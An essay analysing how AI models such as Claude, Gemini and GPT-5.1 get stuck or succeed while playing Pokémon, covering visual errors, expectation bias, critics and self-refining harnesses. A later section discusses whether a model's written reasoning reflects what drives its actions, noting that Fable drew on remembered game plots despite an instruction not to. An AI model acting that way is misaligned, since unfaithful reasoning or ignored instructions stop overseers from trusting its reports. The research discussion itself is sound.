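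Expecting to find something can also be reasonable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an elevator is five times as likely as a wall to look like a certain grey patch. If Claude starts with a 1% estimate that the patch is an elevator, seeing it should raise that estimate to about 5%. If Claude starts at 50%, the estimate should rise to 83%. The elevator was in that direction, so a high starting estimate made some sense. Claude's error was to keep believing in the elevator after it had walked up to the wall and nothing had happened.

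Opus 4.7 did this less, although it isn't clear that its expectations had less influence. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* points out that the model may just have made fewer visual mistakes of every kind.

### Seeing something and dismissing it

In Silph Co., Claude Opus 4.5 placed little value on items lying on the ground and walked past them without picking them up. A viewer wrote during its second week there that Claude was also convinced the key card it needed wasn't one of these items. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* adds that Claude often failed to see items, and that it rarely noticed the card and, when it did, tended to dismiss it as an unimportant character.

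The harness put a small text label on characters and items, so Claude didn't have to rely on the picture to know that something was there. Better vision might have stopped Claude from mistaking the card for a person, but it wouldn't have helped when Claude recognised an item and left it on the floor. The belief that items weren't useful was also hard to correct, because a player who never picks them up doesn't find out what they are good for.

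People who watched the same run can disagree about whether a model saw something. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 couldn't see the switches in Victory Road. A commenter replies that 4.6 certainly could, and probably 4.5 too. According to the commenter, Opus 4.6 noticed that one tile looked different and sometimes wrote that it might be a switch, but at other times took it for an item, which it had little interest in, or for "floor decoration". The commenter concludes that this was mainly a failure of reasoning, since the one odd-looking tile in a room is the obvious place to push a boulder.

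I find the commenter's account more convincing for Opus 4.6 because it cites what the model wrote about the tile. It also means that it's risky to conclude from watching a stream that a model couldn't see an object, since a model that saw the object and ignored it would press the same buttons.

### Experiments on expectation

In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take in both images and text, for something close to the elevator error. For each of 258 photographs, they chose an object that was there, such as a newspaper, and a similar-looking one that wasn't, such as a magazine. They then asked four kinds of question. Two asked whether an object was in the picture, and two assumed it was there and asked where. The right response to the last two was to point out that the object wasn't there.

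The paper tested five of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the average share of correct answers for those five, calculated from the paper's results.

| Question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the picture? (It is) | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the magazine in the picture? (It isn't) | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Where is some other absent object? | 84.7% | 74.4% |
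| Where is the magazine? | 60.9% | 40.2% |

Reasoning made little difference when the models only had to say whether something was there. It did the most harm when the question was worded as if an absent object were present and the picture contained something similar. When reasoning models got these questions wrong, more than two thirds of the time the same model had correctly said the object was absent when asked directly. So these models could usually see well enough, but went wrong when they reasoned from a false assumption.

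In one example, a model was confident that the picture contained no license plate. But it thought it had to answer the question, so it looked for a sign that could pass for a plate and gave its position. Claude's mistake with the grey wall looks similar, because Claude had already seen what the real elevator looked like.

The experiment differs from Claude's case in an important way, because a user's question implied that the object was there, and a model trained to be helpful may go along with the user. Nobody asked Claude where the elevator was. But Claude's own goals and notes are also text in its context, and a goal to find the elevator "on the right" implies that it is there, much as a question would. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a small model that wrote in its notes that no direction of movement worked, then believed the note over the live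 screen for more than 1,800 turns.

Expectations can also come from training, as with the blue roof. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked models to count features in altered versions of familiar images, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three. The models averaged 17% accuracy. Removing the background, which made the familiar subject less obvious, added 21 percentage points, so the models could count better than they first had. With more reasoning, accuracy rose to about 40%, then fell as the models reasoned further.

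*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found a more general drawback of reasoning. All eight reasoning models it tested made more visual errors than the models they were built from. Wang and colleagues found almost no such increase on simple questions, possibly because they tested newer and mostly larger models.

### Does attention filter things out?

The viewer who described the Rocket Hideout thinks Claude's attention mechanism filters out whatever seems irrelevant, so that it effectively never reaches the parts of the model that make decisions. Attention is the calculation that sets how strongly each piece of the input influences the processing of the others. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) cites some evidence that it affects whether a model relies on what it sees or what it expects. Ortu and colleagues found that changing selected parts of the attention mechanism moved a model's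 answers towards the image or towards its stored knowledge.

A goal also changes which parts of a picture a model treats as important. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) gave two models 4,887 scenes, told them either to search for an object or to view the scene freely, and compared their predictions with where people had looked. The predictions matched better when the models had the same goal as the people, even in scenes that didn't contain the object. This focus is normally useful, and the result doesn't show that the models miss the rest of the picture.

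The filtering explanation doesn't fit well with false sightings like the grey wall. Wang and colleagues measured attention in 50 pairs of questions. When the question was worded as if there was a magazine, the model's answer gave the newspaper 17.4% more attention per word than when the question was only whether there was one. The model was misinterpreting the evidence against the magazine rather than ignoring it. Wang and colleagues didn't study overlooked objects, so filtering could still explain the arrows.

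### The gorilla and the arrows

People also miss things in plain sight when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In one experiment, many people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. In another, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules didn't report an image of a gorilla the size of a matchbox, though many had looked directly at it.

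In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) adapted this for four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to medical images, most of them chest X-rays, and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When Shin asked the models to describe everything they saw, they mentioned the star in 79% to 96% of cases.

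The effect also appeared without pictures. Shin gave the models 64 written cases that described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous problem. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the other problem in only 8% of cases, and the Claude models in about half. When asked for all significant findings, every model reported it almost every time. Misreading images can't explain this, so a narrow task can make a model leave out information it has clearly received.

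Shin measured what the models reported, which may not be everything they detected. A model asked to count ribs may leave out a star because nobody asked about it. Shin replies that the people in the gorilla experiment were also following an instruction. But those people hadn't noticed the gorilla, while a model may have detected the star and left it out as irrelevant. Shin also warns that the causes in models and people probably differ, because these models don't have the same limit on attention.

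The arrows in the Rocket Hideout also differ from the gorilla because they were relevant to the task: they led to the elevator, while the gorilla had nothing to do with counting passes. If Claude had noticed the arrows and understood where they led, it would have had good reason to write about them. But it might have noticed them and ruled them out because they pointed left. Erika's tree fits the filtering explanation better, because Claude walked past it while looking for an open path and spotted it minutes later, after giving up on finding one.

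A researcher could test this with saved screenshots, which would measure how well a model reads the screen separately from how well it plays. *Where It Breaks* (2026) did this for Pac-Man. A model adapted to the game transcribed 37,797 of 37,800 squares correctly, though all the screenshots came from one familiar maze. For the Rocket Hideout, the researcher would show Opus 4.5 the screens from its dozens of visits, without its notes or history, and ask it to list everything around the player. They would then ask again after telling it that the elevator was just to the right. If it listed the arrows only the first time, expectation would be the likely cause. If it missed them both times, the problem would be in how it reads images. If it listed them both times, the researcher would have to look at the notes and history it had during the run.

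## Blaming the game and misjudging progress

A stuck player can make up for poor eyesight or an incorrect note by noticing that something is wrong and working out what it is. The player has to judge where the character is, what the search so far has ruled out, whether the run is making progress, and whether the player or the game is at fault. The models sometimes got each of these wrong. *Research Notes* traces much of their strange reasoning to a failure to separate what is probably or definitely true from what is unlikely or impossible.

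### Where the character is

The models' own location should have been the easiest thing for them to work out, because the harness usually supplied it. In the tests of Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in *Research Notes*, a text tag gave the models their current location. They freely made up a location and acted on it when the tag was missing, but even when they had the tag, they often wrote that it was "clearly in error" and gave reasons. The tester had even seen a model speculate that it must have teleported four cities away. The models stopped disputing the tag only when the prompt sternly warned them that it came straight from the game's memory and that they must trust it absolutely.

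Claude did the same on the public stream. It decided that the gym in Cerulean City was the "Trashed House", a burgled home elsewhere in the city, and that the game's memory must be wrong. It had much better reason to doubt its own identification of the building. If, to use invented figures, the location label in the game's memory is wrong once in a million readings and a player misidentifies one building in twenty, then the label is at fault in only about one in 50,000 disagreements.

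A harness without a tag can't correct the model. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* mentions a run of Pokémon Crystal in which a Qwen model that saw only screenshots thought it was in Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town. Red and Blue begin in that town, but Crystal begins in a different region.

### What the search has ruled out

Claude also marked the Trashed House as "explored" in its notes, though it had never explored the back half. The route south out of Cerulean runs through that half, and Claude then failed to find the exit for days.

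If Claude had given the exit a 60% chance of being in the house, split evenly between front and back, and a 40% chance of being elsewhere, it should have lowered the chance for the house to 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7) after finding nothing in the front. Claude instead wrote "explored", which treated that chance as zero.

Claude made the opposite mistake at the eastern wall, which it kept rechecking even after correctly noting that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" there. The viewer who reported this on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* thinks the note had no effect because Claude never gets impatient.

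A thorough test can also prove nothing if it is done under the wrong conditions. The reader who played games as a child without understanding the English text once used a healing potion on a Pokémon at full health, and because nothing happened, the potion seemed useless. Similarly, Claude searched Cerulean's southern wall before visiting Bill, so even checking every tile would not have shown it what to do next.

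Even careful records don't guarantee success. The vision-only experiment also had Claude Fable 5 play a Chinese version of Crystal, where it had to cross Route 29. Fable correctly worked out that a player can jump down the ledges there but can't climb back up. It tried the gaps along the ledges, wrote down each failure and revised its plan. Over the 763-turn session, it replayed the game from the beginning three times and never got across. A way across exists, so Fable either hadn't tried the right place or had wrongly ruled it out.

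### Whether the run is getting anywhere

Claude 3.7 mistook its blackout in Mt. Moon for success and deleted its notes on the cave. It could have caught the mistake by logic alone, because a blackout returns the player to a Pokémon Center they have already visited, so it can't take them past a cave for the first time. But by then, the only record of Claude's earlier visit to that Center may have been a line in a summary, if there was any record at all.

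Deleting the notes made the false belief more damaging. If Claude had archived them instead, it could have used them again when it found itself back in the cave. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* quotes a friend imitating the habit: "Oh I've achieved my goal!", then "Time to delete all my past files about achieving this goal!"

The comments on that post include a story about a child who also misunderstood a blackout. The child reached Mt. Moon in Pokémon Blue, and the whole team fainted. Thinking this meant the game was lost, the child deleted the save file and started again. Claude had mistaken a blackout for success, but both threw away work they could have used.

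Models also gave up on approaches that were working. In the tests in *Research Notes*, the prompt told Claude to explore Viridian Forest by "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before backing up and trying the next. Claude made a decent attempt, then lost confidence just short of the exit. A year later, Opus 4.7's notes and screenshots showed that a switch in Victory Road lay to the left of a boulder, but it still took the model nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

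Claude 3.7 had trouble telling useful clues from useless ones on the S.S. Anne, a ship where the player must meet the captain to get CUT. It repeatedly left the ship because it treated a passenger's remark as critical to the story. It also mistook several passengers for the captain and talked to them for hours, trying to find a way to make them hand over the item.

The tester in *Research Notes* tried to make a lack of progress easier to notice. The model could mark a checkpoint whenever it thought it had achieved something. If too long passed without one, the harness drew a blue box on every tile the model had already visited. This helped only slightly, and a model that wrongly thought it had made progress could still mark a checkpoint and keep the boxes from appearing.

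Models do seem able to judge some kinds of difficulty. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue* points out that Gemini chose when to call its helpers, which suggests that it could tell routine situations from complex ones. But it's easier to recognize that a maze is complicated than that a plan for it has stopped working, and during its "panic" Gemini neglected even the pathfinder.

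*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* suggests that "realizing when you're stuck" may be a harder computational problem than people instinctively think. A footnote half-jokingly compares it to the halting problem, the mathematical result that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. The comparison isn't exact, because a Game Boy has a limited number of states, but it fits the experience of playing, since a player in the middle of a search may not be able to tell whether it will succeed in an hour or never.

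The people running and watching the streams had this problem too. Viewers gave up on runs that Claude later rescued. For Gemini's second run, Zhang decided to be much slower to judge the model stuck. Weeks might pass before he considered a situation truly "hard-stuck", and he would then improve the harness and start the run again.

### Suspecting the game

In June 2024, eight months before the public stream, an early version of Claude got stuck in a corner and wrote a letter formally requesting a reset of the game. Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?* covers this in half a sentence and doesn't quote the letter or say whether Claude got its reset. *On Getting Unstuck* adds that Claude was frustrated, which Dexerto doesn't mention, but this account comes from the list that Opus 4.7 wrote almost two years later.

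Asking for a reset isn't quite the same as claiming that the game is broken. The letter was also less absurd than it sounds, since somebody at Anthropic evidently read it. But the character could have left the corner the way it came in, and a reset would have returned the same model to the start of the game, no better at getting out of corners.

Claude 3.7 suspected the game more directly in its first public run, in which it never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. Near the end, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, it kept walking in circles, entering the same buildings and complaining that the game might be broken.

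The post says that this run reached Vermilion City, which doesn't fit the rest of its account. Vermilion lies south of Cerulean, and Claude couldn't have gone south without visiting Bill. The post describes its account of the failure as simplified, but Claude was still searching Cerulean's southern wall at the end, so the mention of Vermilion is more likely to be the mistake.

The complaint was probably more a symptom of Claude's trouble than its cause. Claude kept playing after it suspected the game was broken and moved on to the next item in the rotation, but it didn't think of talking to Bill. Blaming the game may have made that idea slightly less likely, because a player who thinks the game is broken has no reason to look in new places for something they missed.

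Opus 4.6 had a milder doubt in Victory Road, where it began to question whether there was a switch at all, although it had sometimes noticed the right tile. A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says it also went back to bumping into walls in case they hid invisible doors.

People also blame the game. One reader compared Claude to a teenager who loses a gunfight in *Call of Duty* and blames a slow connection. Another thought that an actual six-year-old playing on Twitch would also complain that the game must be broken.

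### When something really was wrong

Zhang's one specific hint to Gemini concerned a real bug in Red and Blue. It affects the Lift Key, which works the elevator in the Rocket Hideout. A member of Team Rocket has the key, but the player gets it only by talking to him again after beating him. A player who gets nothing from the battle and reasonably decides not to return will be stuck. Zhang notes on the *Gemini Plays Pokemon* page that the game's makers fixed the bug in Yellow. This is one of the few places in the game where Claude's habit of going back to people it had already beaten would help.

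Gemini spent four hours stuck on one of the Cycling Road's two trap tiles because Zhang's harness put a delay between button presses. The usual ways out had all failed, which was good evidence that something unusual was going on, but Google doesn't say whether Gemini suspected a fault. Gemini eventually escaped by using FLY, which would have worked whether the cause was the game, the harness or Gemini itself, so it didn't need the right diagnosis as long as it kept trying different things.

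In the Seafoam Islands, the player pushes boulders through holes across five floors to block fast currents. Google says that Gemini encountered a previously unknown bug in the game's code there, probably the first bug in the game that an AI had found. Google doesn't describe the bug or say that Gemini recognised it as one. It cites a post by someone called MrCheeze, so a person may have identified the bug. The bug didn't stop Gemini from leaving the islands and finishing the game.

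These cases suggest that a model that suspected the game was broken would occasionally be right. But Gemini's two runs lasted about 1,220 hours in total, and the four hours on the Cycling Road were only about 0.3% of that. Even if some other faults went unreported, a model that blamed the game whenever it was stuck would nearly always have been wrong.

### How to tell a fault from a mistake

Repeated failure is poor evidence that the game is at fault, because a player who has misunderstood something will fail just as reliably. Suppose that when a character won't move, the game has frozen one time in 1,000. After fifty more attempts to walk into the same wall, the chance of a freeze is still one in 1,000, because the character would stay put in either case.

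Opening the menu is a better test. If the menu appears, the game hasn't frozen. Suppose that in a working game the menu fails to appear only one time in 100, perhaps because a button press didn't register. If it doesn't appear, the chance of a freeze rises from 0.1% to about 9%. Failing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise it to about 91%. Two well-chosen tests are therefore far more informative than hundreds of steps into a wall.

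A softlock is harder to establish, because the menu still opens and the game still responds. The best evidence is a reason why no available action can help. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes a real example in the battle against Lorelei, one of the Elite Four. The player's Pokémon can only repeat a move that never runs out, and Lorelei's Pokémon always heals long before it would faint. The chance of getting out is around 1 in 68 quindecillion (a 50-digit number). A player in that battle could see the cycle repeat and explain why it continues, whereas Claude in Cerulean had only a list of places where it hadn't found an exit.

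A model can mistake a fault in the harness for a fault in the game, because it sees the result of its button presses but not how the software sent them. On the Cycling Road, a person holding a Game Boy could have shown that the harness was to blame by pressing the buttons faster, but Gemini had no way to do that. A model in this position has good reason to ask for help, preferably with a list of what it has tried and what happened each time. Unlike a bare request for a reset, the list would give the developer something to check.

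Prompts can also make a model more or less suspicious. The instruction to trust the location tag makes sense for a tag that the harness reads from the game's memory. Extending it to everything the harness does would be a mistake, because the harness was at fault on the Cycling Road. The prompt in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* is less absolute. It says a frozen game is "almost never the explanation" and suggests a wall, an unnoticed menu or a wrong assumption instead. If the model has written in its notes that it is stuck, the prompt tells it to treat this as a guess, read the screen again and take one concrete action.

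The author added that rule after abandoning the run in which a small model trusted its note over the screen. The post reports no such mistake in Fable 5's run under the new prompt, but Fable is a far stronger model and might have avoided it without the rule.

### Does the visible reasoning show what drives the action?

A model could write that the game is broken and still play as before, or it could act on a suspicion that it never writes down. Claude's note at the eastern wall suggested that it would walk away, but it did not.

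Written reasoning is more informative when something outside the model can confirm it. Fable 5 played a Chinese translation of FireRed under a prompt that told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. At turn 78, it noted that its rival would pick Charmander and that it would have to collect an item called Oak's Parcel. The rival picked Charmander on the next turn, and a shop clerk handed over the parcel at turn 219. The game hadn't mentioned the parcel by turn 78, so the name must have come from training.

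This shows that Fable remembered the plot despite the instruction, but not that the memory caused any particular button press. Much later, Fable wrote that it recognised an opponent from FireRed and was trying to recall his team. The author treats such remarks as the model's description of itself, not as a direct view of what happens inside the network.

Readers may also be seeing an edited version of a model's thinking. The "thinking chains" in the post's title were summaries, because the author received Fable's thinking in that form. A summary can leave out a doubt, or turn "maybe the game is broken" into "the game is broken", which makes it harder to judge how firmly the model believed it. The paragraph that Engadget saw before each of Claude's moves could have been all of the model's thinking or only what it wrote after thinking.

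Even a model's complete text can leave out a cause of its behaviour, as happened when Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards desperation. The researchers knew the cause only because they had applied the steering themselves, whereas someone watching a stream has only the model's output and actions to go on.

A researcher could test Claude's suspicions of the game in a similar way, by changing the text instead of the activations. They would save the game and the context just after Claude wrote that the game might be broken, make many copies, and in half of them replace that sentence with one saying that Claude had probably overlooked something. If the edited copies tried more new places than the unedited ones, the written suspicion had been affecting Claude's choices. If both groups kept cycling through the same places, Claude would have searched the same way without it.

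The researcher could also plant a reason for suspicion, such as a false line in the notes saying the game had crashed in this town before. They would count how often the line changed what Claude did and how often Claude mentioned it in its reasoning. If the line changed Claude's behaviour in 40 runs and Claude mentioned it in only 10 of those, a viewer relying on the reasoning would miss the cause three times out of four.

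## What helped: critics, harness changes and newer models

Claude Opus 4.5 got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps in late 2025. Claude 3.7 took 69 to 78 hours earlier that year, or about 17,000 to 20,000 actions at roughly 250 an hour. Anthropic had released several models in between, but Hershey had also changed the harness, so we can't tell from the drop alone which mattered more. Runs that changed only the model or only the harness are better evidence, but there are few of them.

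### Different models in the same harness

Google compares one run of Gemini 2.5 Pro with two runs of the smaller 2.5 Flash in Zhang's harness, up to the second badge. It concludes that the model had a strong effect on performance. Flash couldn't plan routes as long as Pro's, and it often failed to find simpler ones too. All three runs started with Charmander, so the choice of first Pokémon can't explain the difference.

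The swap probably changed more than the player, because the pathfinder and the critic are also instances of the model. Flash would have had worse directions and criticism as well as worse judgement. A run with a Flash player and a Pro pathfinder would show how much of the gap came from route planning.

Zhang's Crystal race between Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Pro was a similar comparison over a whole game. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Gemini 3 Pro finished at least twice, and perhaps eight times, as fast. The range is probably so wide because 2.5 Pro had won only four of the 16 badges, so its finishing time is a guess. Counting hours also makes Gemini 3 Pro look slower than it was. Zhang writes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* that it was overloaded and down for long spans much more often than 2.5 Pro.

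### Claude's slow progress to the end of the game

Anthropic's next four models after Claude 3.7 (Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) got no further in the story. They reached the familiar places faster, but were stuck at the Rocket Hideout and Erika's Gym for months. A chart of badges would not show that they were getting better at the parts of the game they could already do.

Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to get past both places. Viewers saw it notice more often when events in its context were repeating and then try something else. It could also refer back to roughly the last 15 minutes of play, whereas Claude 3.7 rarely seemed to use anything older than a few messages, even when the text was still in its context. Opus 4.5 also read its notes more reliably. With earlier models, viewers used to guess whether Claude would look at its notes and which part it would read.

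Opus 4.5 still stalled for very long stretches. It won all eight badges but was stuck in Victory Road at 230,000 steps, having spent about 70% of those steps on two buildings, Silph Co. and the mansion on Cinnabar Island.

Opus 4.6 then started a new game and reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with roughly 200,000 for Opus 4.5. Like Opus 4.5, it got stuck there for months, so comparing only how far the two models got would miss the more than sixfold improvement.

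Better notes may explain part of this. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes Anthropic's published comparison of the files two models had kept after 14,000 steps. Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders, including one that listed lessons from its failures, and had won three badges. The comparison can't show how much the files helped, because a model that plays better also has more useful things to record.

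#### How Opus 4.7 finished

Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, more than a year after the stream began. It could see the switches in Victory Road that had held up both its predecessors. It also understood that trainers challenge the player on sight, and could walk around them when they were on the screen. Earlier models had treated these battles as more or less random.

Claude Opus 4.7 needed a couple of attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. After losing a close battle to the Champion, it worked out what it had lacked, bought healing items and revives, and remembered to use a revive on its Ivysaur in the final battle. Claude 3.7, by contrast, had mistaken a defeat in Mt. Moon for progress.

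The harness changed for this run too. Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving screenshots to look at later. He also let Claude press A several times in one step during dialogue and menus. But by then he had removed the critic, the hints about the picture and some of the general advice in the prompt, and had loosened the limits he had set on Claude's note files and button presses to prevent mistakes.

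The zoom tool probably wasn't decisive, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. Being able to press A several times in one step may have helped more, because running away from wild Pokémon then took fewer steps and left more of the context for the boulder puzzles. As a made-up example, if each escape took two steps instead of six, 50 escapes would add 200 fewer steps to the context.

Claude Opus 4.7 was also lucky not to have DIG. According to viewers, earlier Claude models used the move to leave caves when they got confused, often losing hours of progress. This resembles Gemini's tendency to look for an escape during its "panic", although confusion rather than low health seemed to trigger Claude's behavior. Opus 4.7 had a full team when it found the item that teaches DIG, and none of its Pokémon could learn the move. It later threw the item away to make space. One viewer thought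 it would have finished even with DIG, because its notes on the boulder puzzles were good enough to solve each one several times.

Opus 4.7's better vision is the most likely reason that it finished and Opus 4.6 didn't. But nobody ran 4.6 in the new harness without DIG, so we don't know whether it would have stayed stuck.

### When a critic helps and when it makes things worse

Opus 4.7's win shows that a strong enough model can finish the game without a critic, but critics may still have helped weaker models. In its second public run, Claude 3.7 left Mt. Moon after its critic detected the repeated blackouts, although the same critic had earlier reinforced the false belief that led to them. Gemini's critic was meant to point out hallucinations, but Google says it was also one of the causes of Gemini's fixations, which were "not an uncommon occurrence".

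A critic that reads the same text as the player often can't tell whether a statement in it is true. The table compares two hypothetical critics judging a statement that has a 50% chance of being true, such as "the guard wants a key". One can check the statement against the game, and the other can only compare it with the player's notes.

| Invented critic | Approves a true statement | Approves a false statement | Chance it is true after one approval | After four approvals |
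|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the game | 80% | 20% | 80% | 99.6% |
| Reads the same notes | 95% | 90% | 51% | 55% |

Each approval multiplies the odds that a statement is true by the critic's approval rate for true statements divided by its rate for false ones. For the critic that checks the game, that is 80% divided by 20%, or 4, so four approvals turn even odds into 256 to 1. For the critic that reads the notes, the factor is only about 1.06, so four approvals raise the probability from 50% to about 55%. Even that is an overestimate, because it assumes the approvals are independent, and a critic that reads the same false note four times will probably make the same mistake each time.

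Gemini's critic ran every 25 turns, so it could give four approvals within 100 turns. A player that mistook these for independent checks would be almost certain of a conclusion that was only slightly more likely than not to be right.

Critics catch loops like the one in Mt. Moon more easily than they catch false statements. Even a critic that is the same model as the player can detect a loop, because it is instructed to look for mistakes rather than choose the next move.

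The critic needs access to enough of the record, though. Claude's deliberate blackouts in Mt. Moon may have been more than 1,000 actions apart, so a critic limited to the last 100 turns, like Gemini's, wouldn't have seen one full cycle. It would have had to rely on summaries for a record of every blackout, and a summary in which each one was listed as a success would hide the problem.

Critics can also interrupt plans that are working. Gemini's first run took 106,505 steps, so one review every 25 steps would mean about 4,260 reviews. If only 5% of them were false alarms, that would be more than 200 false alarms. Claude 3.7 once lost confidence in its search just short of the exit from Viridian Forest, and a false alarm at such a moment could waste many steps.

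A researcher could test critics on saved games, half from runs where the player believed something false and half from runs where it was right. One critic would read the player's full context. Another would get only the recent button presses, screens and locations, without the notes, and a third would be a different model with the full context. The researcher would measure how often each critic caught the false belief and how often it objected to a correct one. I expect the critic without the notes would do best on beliefs like Claude's in Mt. Moon, because the locations would show that Claude had never reached the other side. It might not catch the false belief about the TEA, which came from the model's training.

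### Harnesses that the models build themselves

Zhang gave Gemini less ready-made help over time. *Continual Harness*, by Karten and colleagues with Zhang as joint first author, reports that the runs from Yellow Legacy onwards no longer included the hand-written pathfinder and boulder helper. Gemini instead got a notepad and ways to run code and create its own helpers, which it used to build pathfinders and battle planners. It once found a loophole in a button-pressing tool and turned it into a general command for entering long sequences.

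In Crystal, Gemini wrote a truth table in its notepad for a switch puzzle in the Goldenrod Underground, listing every combination of switches and the result of each. For three on/off switches, such a table has only eight rows, and each test permanently fills in one row. A table like this might have helped Opus 4.5 in the mansion on Cinnabar Island. It wouldn't have stopped Opus from misreading a barrier, but contradictory entries in the same row would have been easier to notice than contradictory sentences in different files.

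In early 2026, Gemini finished Blue again, this time without the map that filled in as it explored, the ready-made helpers or the data showing which tiles it could walk on. Viewers considered this harness comparable to Claude's. With less support, it is easier to see what the model itself contributes.

However, Gemini could still write Python scripts to find routes. A short script can do the searches that the old pathfinder had to write out in text, and it can do them in a fraction of a second without missing a tile. A harness with fewer prepared tools can therefore be more powerful if the model using it programs well.

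Karten and colleagues later automated the work Zhang had done by watching the stream and rewriting the harness. The model plays for a while, and then a critic called the "refiner" checks the recent record for loops, failed tool calls, stalled goals and missed chances to explore. The refiner then rewrites the harness's instructions, helpers, reusable routines and memory, and play continues from the same point. The same model serves as both player and refiner.

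They tested this on Pokémon Emerald with three Gemini 3 models, running each condition at least three times. The simple harness gave each model the screen, a text map of its surroundings and the buttons. The table shows the median share of 31 milestones that each model reached and what the run cost.

| Model | Simple harness | Self-refining harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
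| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13% for about $11 or more |

Pro got slightly further for about 40% less money. Flash gained only about one milestone with the best of three versions of the method, which began with a harness from an earlier run. Results from the other two versions varied more. Flash-Lite did worse with every version, dropping from about six milestones to between one and four.

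Karten and colleagues conclude that a model must be capable enough to use the harness properly. The problem could instead be in the refining, since a weak model may misread its own failures and write bad instructions, much as Gemini's critic reinforced false beliefs. Having Pro refine the harness while Flash-Lite plays would help separate these explanations, because any improvement would point to Flash-Lite's own refining as the problem.

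Weak models can benefit from a harness that somebody else has built. *The PokeAgent Challenge* reports that Gemma3-1B, a very small open model, had an expected win rate of 29% in Pokémon battles on its own and 53% with a harness made by people. That harness can search a few moves ahead so the model doesn't have to, whereas a self-refining harness gives a weak model more work.

### GPT-5.1's Crystal run

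GPT-5.1 finished Crystal in late 2025 in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, only about three times as long as a human player needs. Viewers described its harness as fairly minimal, but it included a map that filled in as the model explored, and the prompt told the model to explore first. A model that explores first nearly always has a text map of its surroundings, so it depends less on reading the picture. It also has a reason to look where it doesn't expect to find anything. One viewer complained that Opus 4.5 could search for days for an entrance 30 tiles to the right without walking more than 20 tiles that way.

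GPT-5.1 may still have gotten stuck in a bad plan during its short run. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten and colleagues list typical failures by model family. GPT models stuck with poor plans for hours or days, Claude models followed false information in their context, and Gemini models went back and forth between contradictory goals. The list fits Claude's time in Mt. Moon well, but it fits Gemini's long search for the TEA less well, because Gemini kept returning to a single wrong goal. Claude also showed the failure listed for GPT models when it stuck with a poor plan for days at Erika's Gym. The list describes what people noticed better than it predicts how each model will fail.

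The paper also describes a newer kind of "panic", in a livestreamed battle between two small open models. By the fourth turn, Qwen-3-14B was filling its reasoning with damage calculations and repeated checks of basic facts about types, while the time to choose a move ran out. This has little in common with Gemini's panic beyond repetition. Removing the time limit might solve Qwen's problem, but it wouldn't have helped Gemini.

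### Fable 5 with screenshots alone

Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed with no map, navigation tool or data from the game's memory. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* says Anthropic didn't publish the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts for that run, so it tested Fable in a similar harness until turn 2,000. Fable won the first badge at turn 1,785, after $65.40 of model use, and had beaten four more trainers on the next road by the end.

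Fable ran low on power points after the first gym, a situation in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had panicked. Fable responded sensibly. It wrote in its notes that it should avoid all battles and tall grass and get to the next Pokémon Center, and it turned down a wild encounter of a kind it had previously sought out. But its situation was easier than many of Gemini's, because it was on an open road rather than deep in a cave and had no pathfinder that it could neglect to use.

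According to the author, Fable rechecked walls it should have remembered, took obviously unnecessary detours, and spent turns rereading menus, but it also learned from its mistakes. After bumping into a ledge on Route 1, it found a gap, noted that ledges can only be crossed in one direction, and had no trouble with them for the rest of the run.

Judging by the list of milestones, Fable seems to have gone one long stretch without much progress in the story. It had beaten the trainers in Viridian Forest by turn 679 but didn't reach the next city until turn 1,381, a gap of 702 turns, or about a third of the whole run. Fable caught a Pikachu in the forest during this time and may have been training its team, so it wasn't necessarily lost. The author published the reasoning and every screenshot, so someone could check how many of those turns Fable spent going in circles.

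Fable did get stuck in the author's comparison run in Crystal, where it started from the beginning three times and never crossed Route 29. The author thinks memory made the difference, because Fable could recall FireRed almost as a script but Crystal's story only roughly. That is plausible, and it would mean that the FireRed win is weaker evidence of how Fable would cope in an unfamiliar place. But Fable's notes carried over between restarts, so the three attempts weren't independent, and one mistaken note about the route could have spoiled more than one of them.

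### What a single run can show

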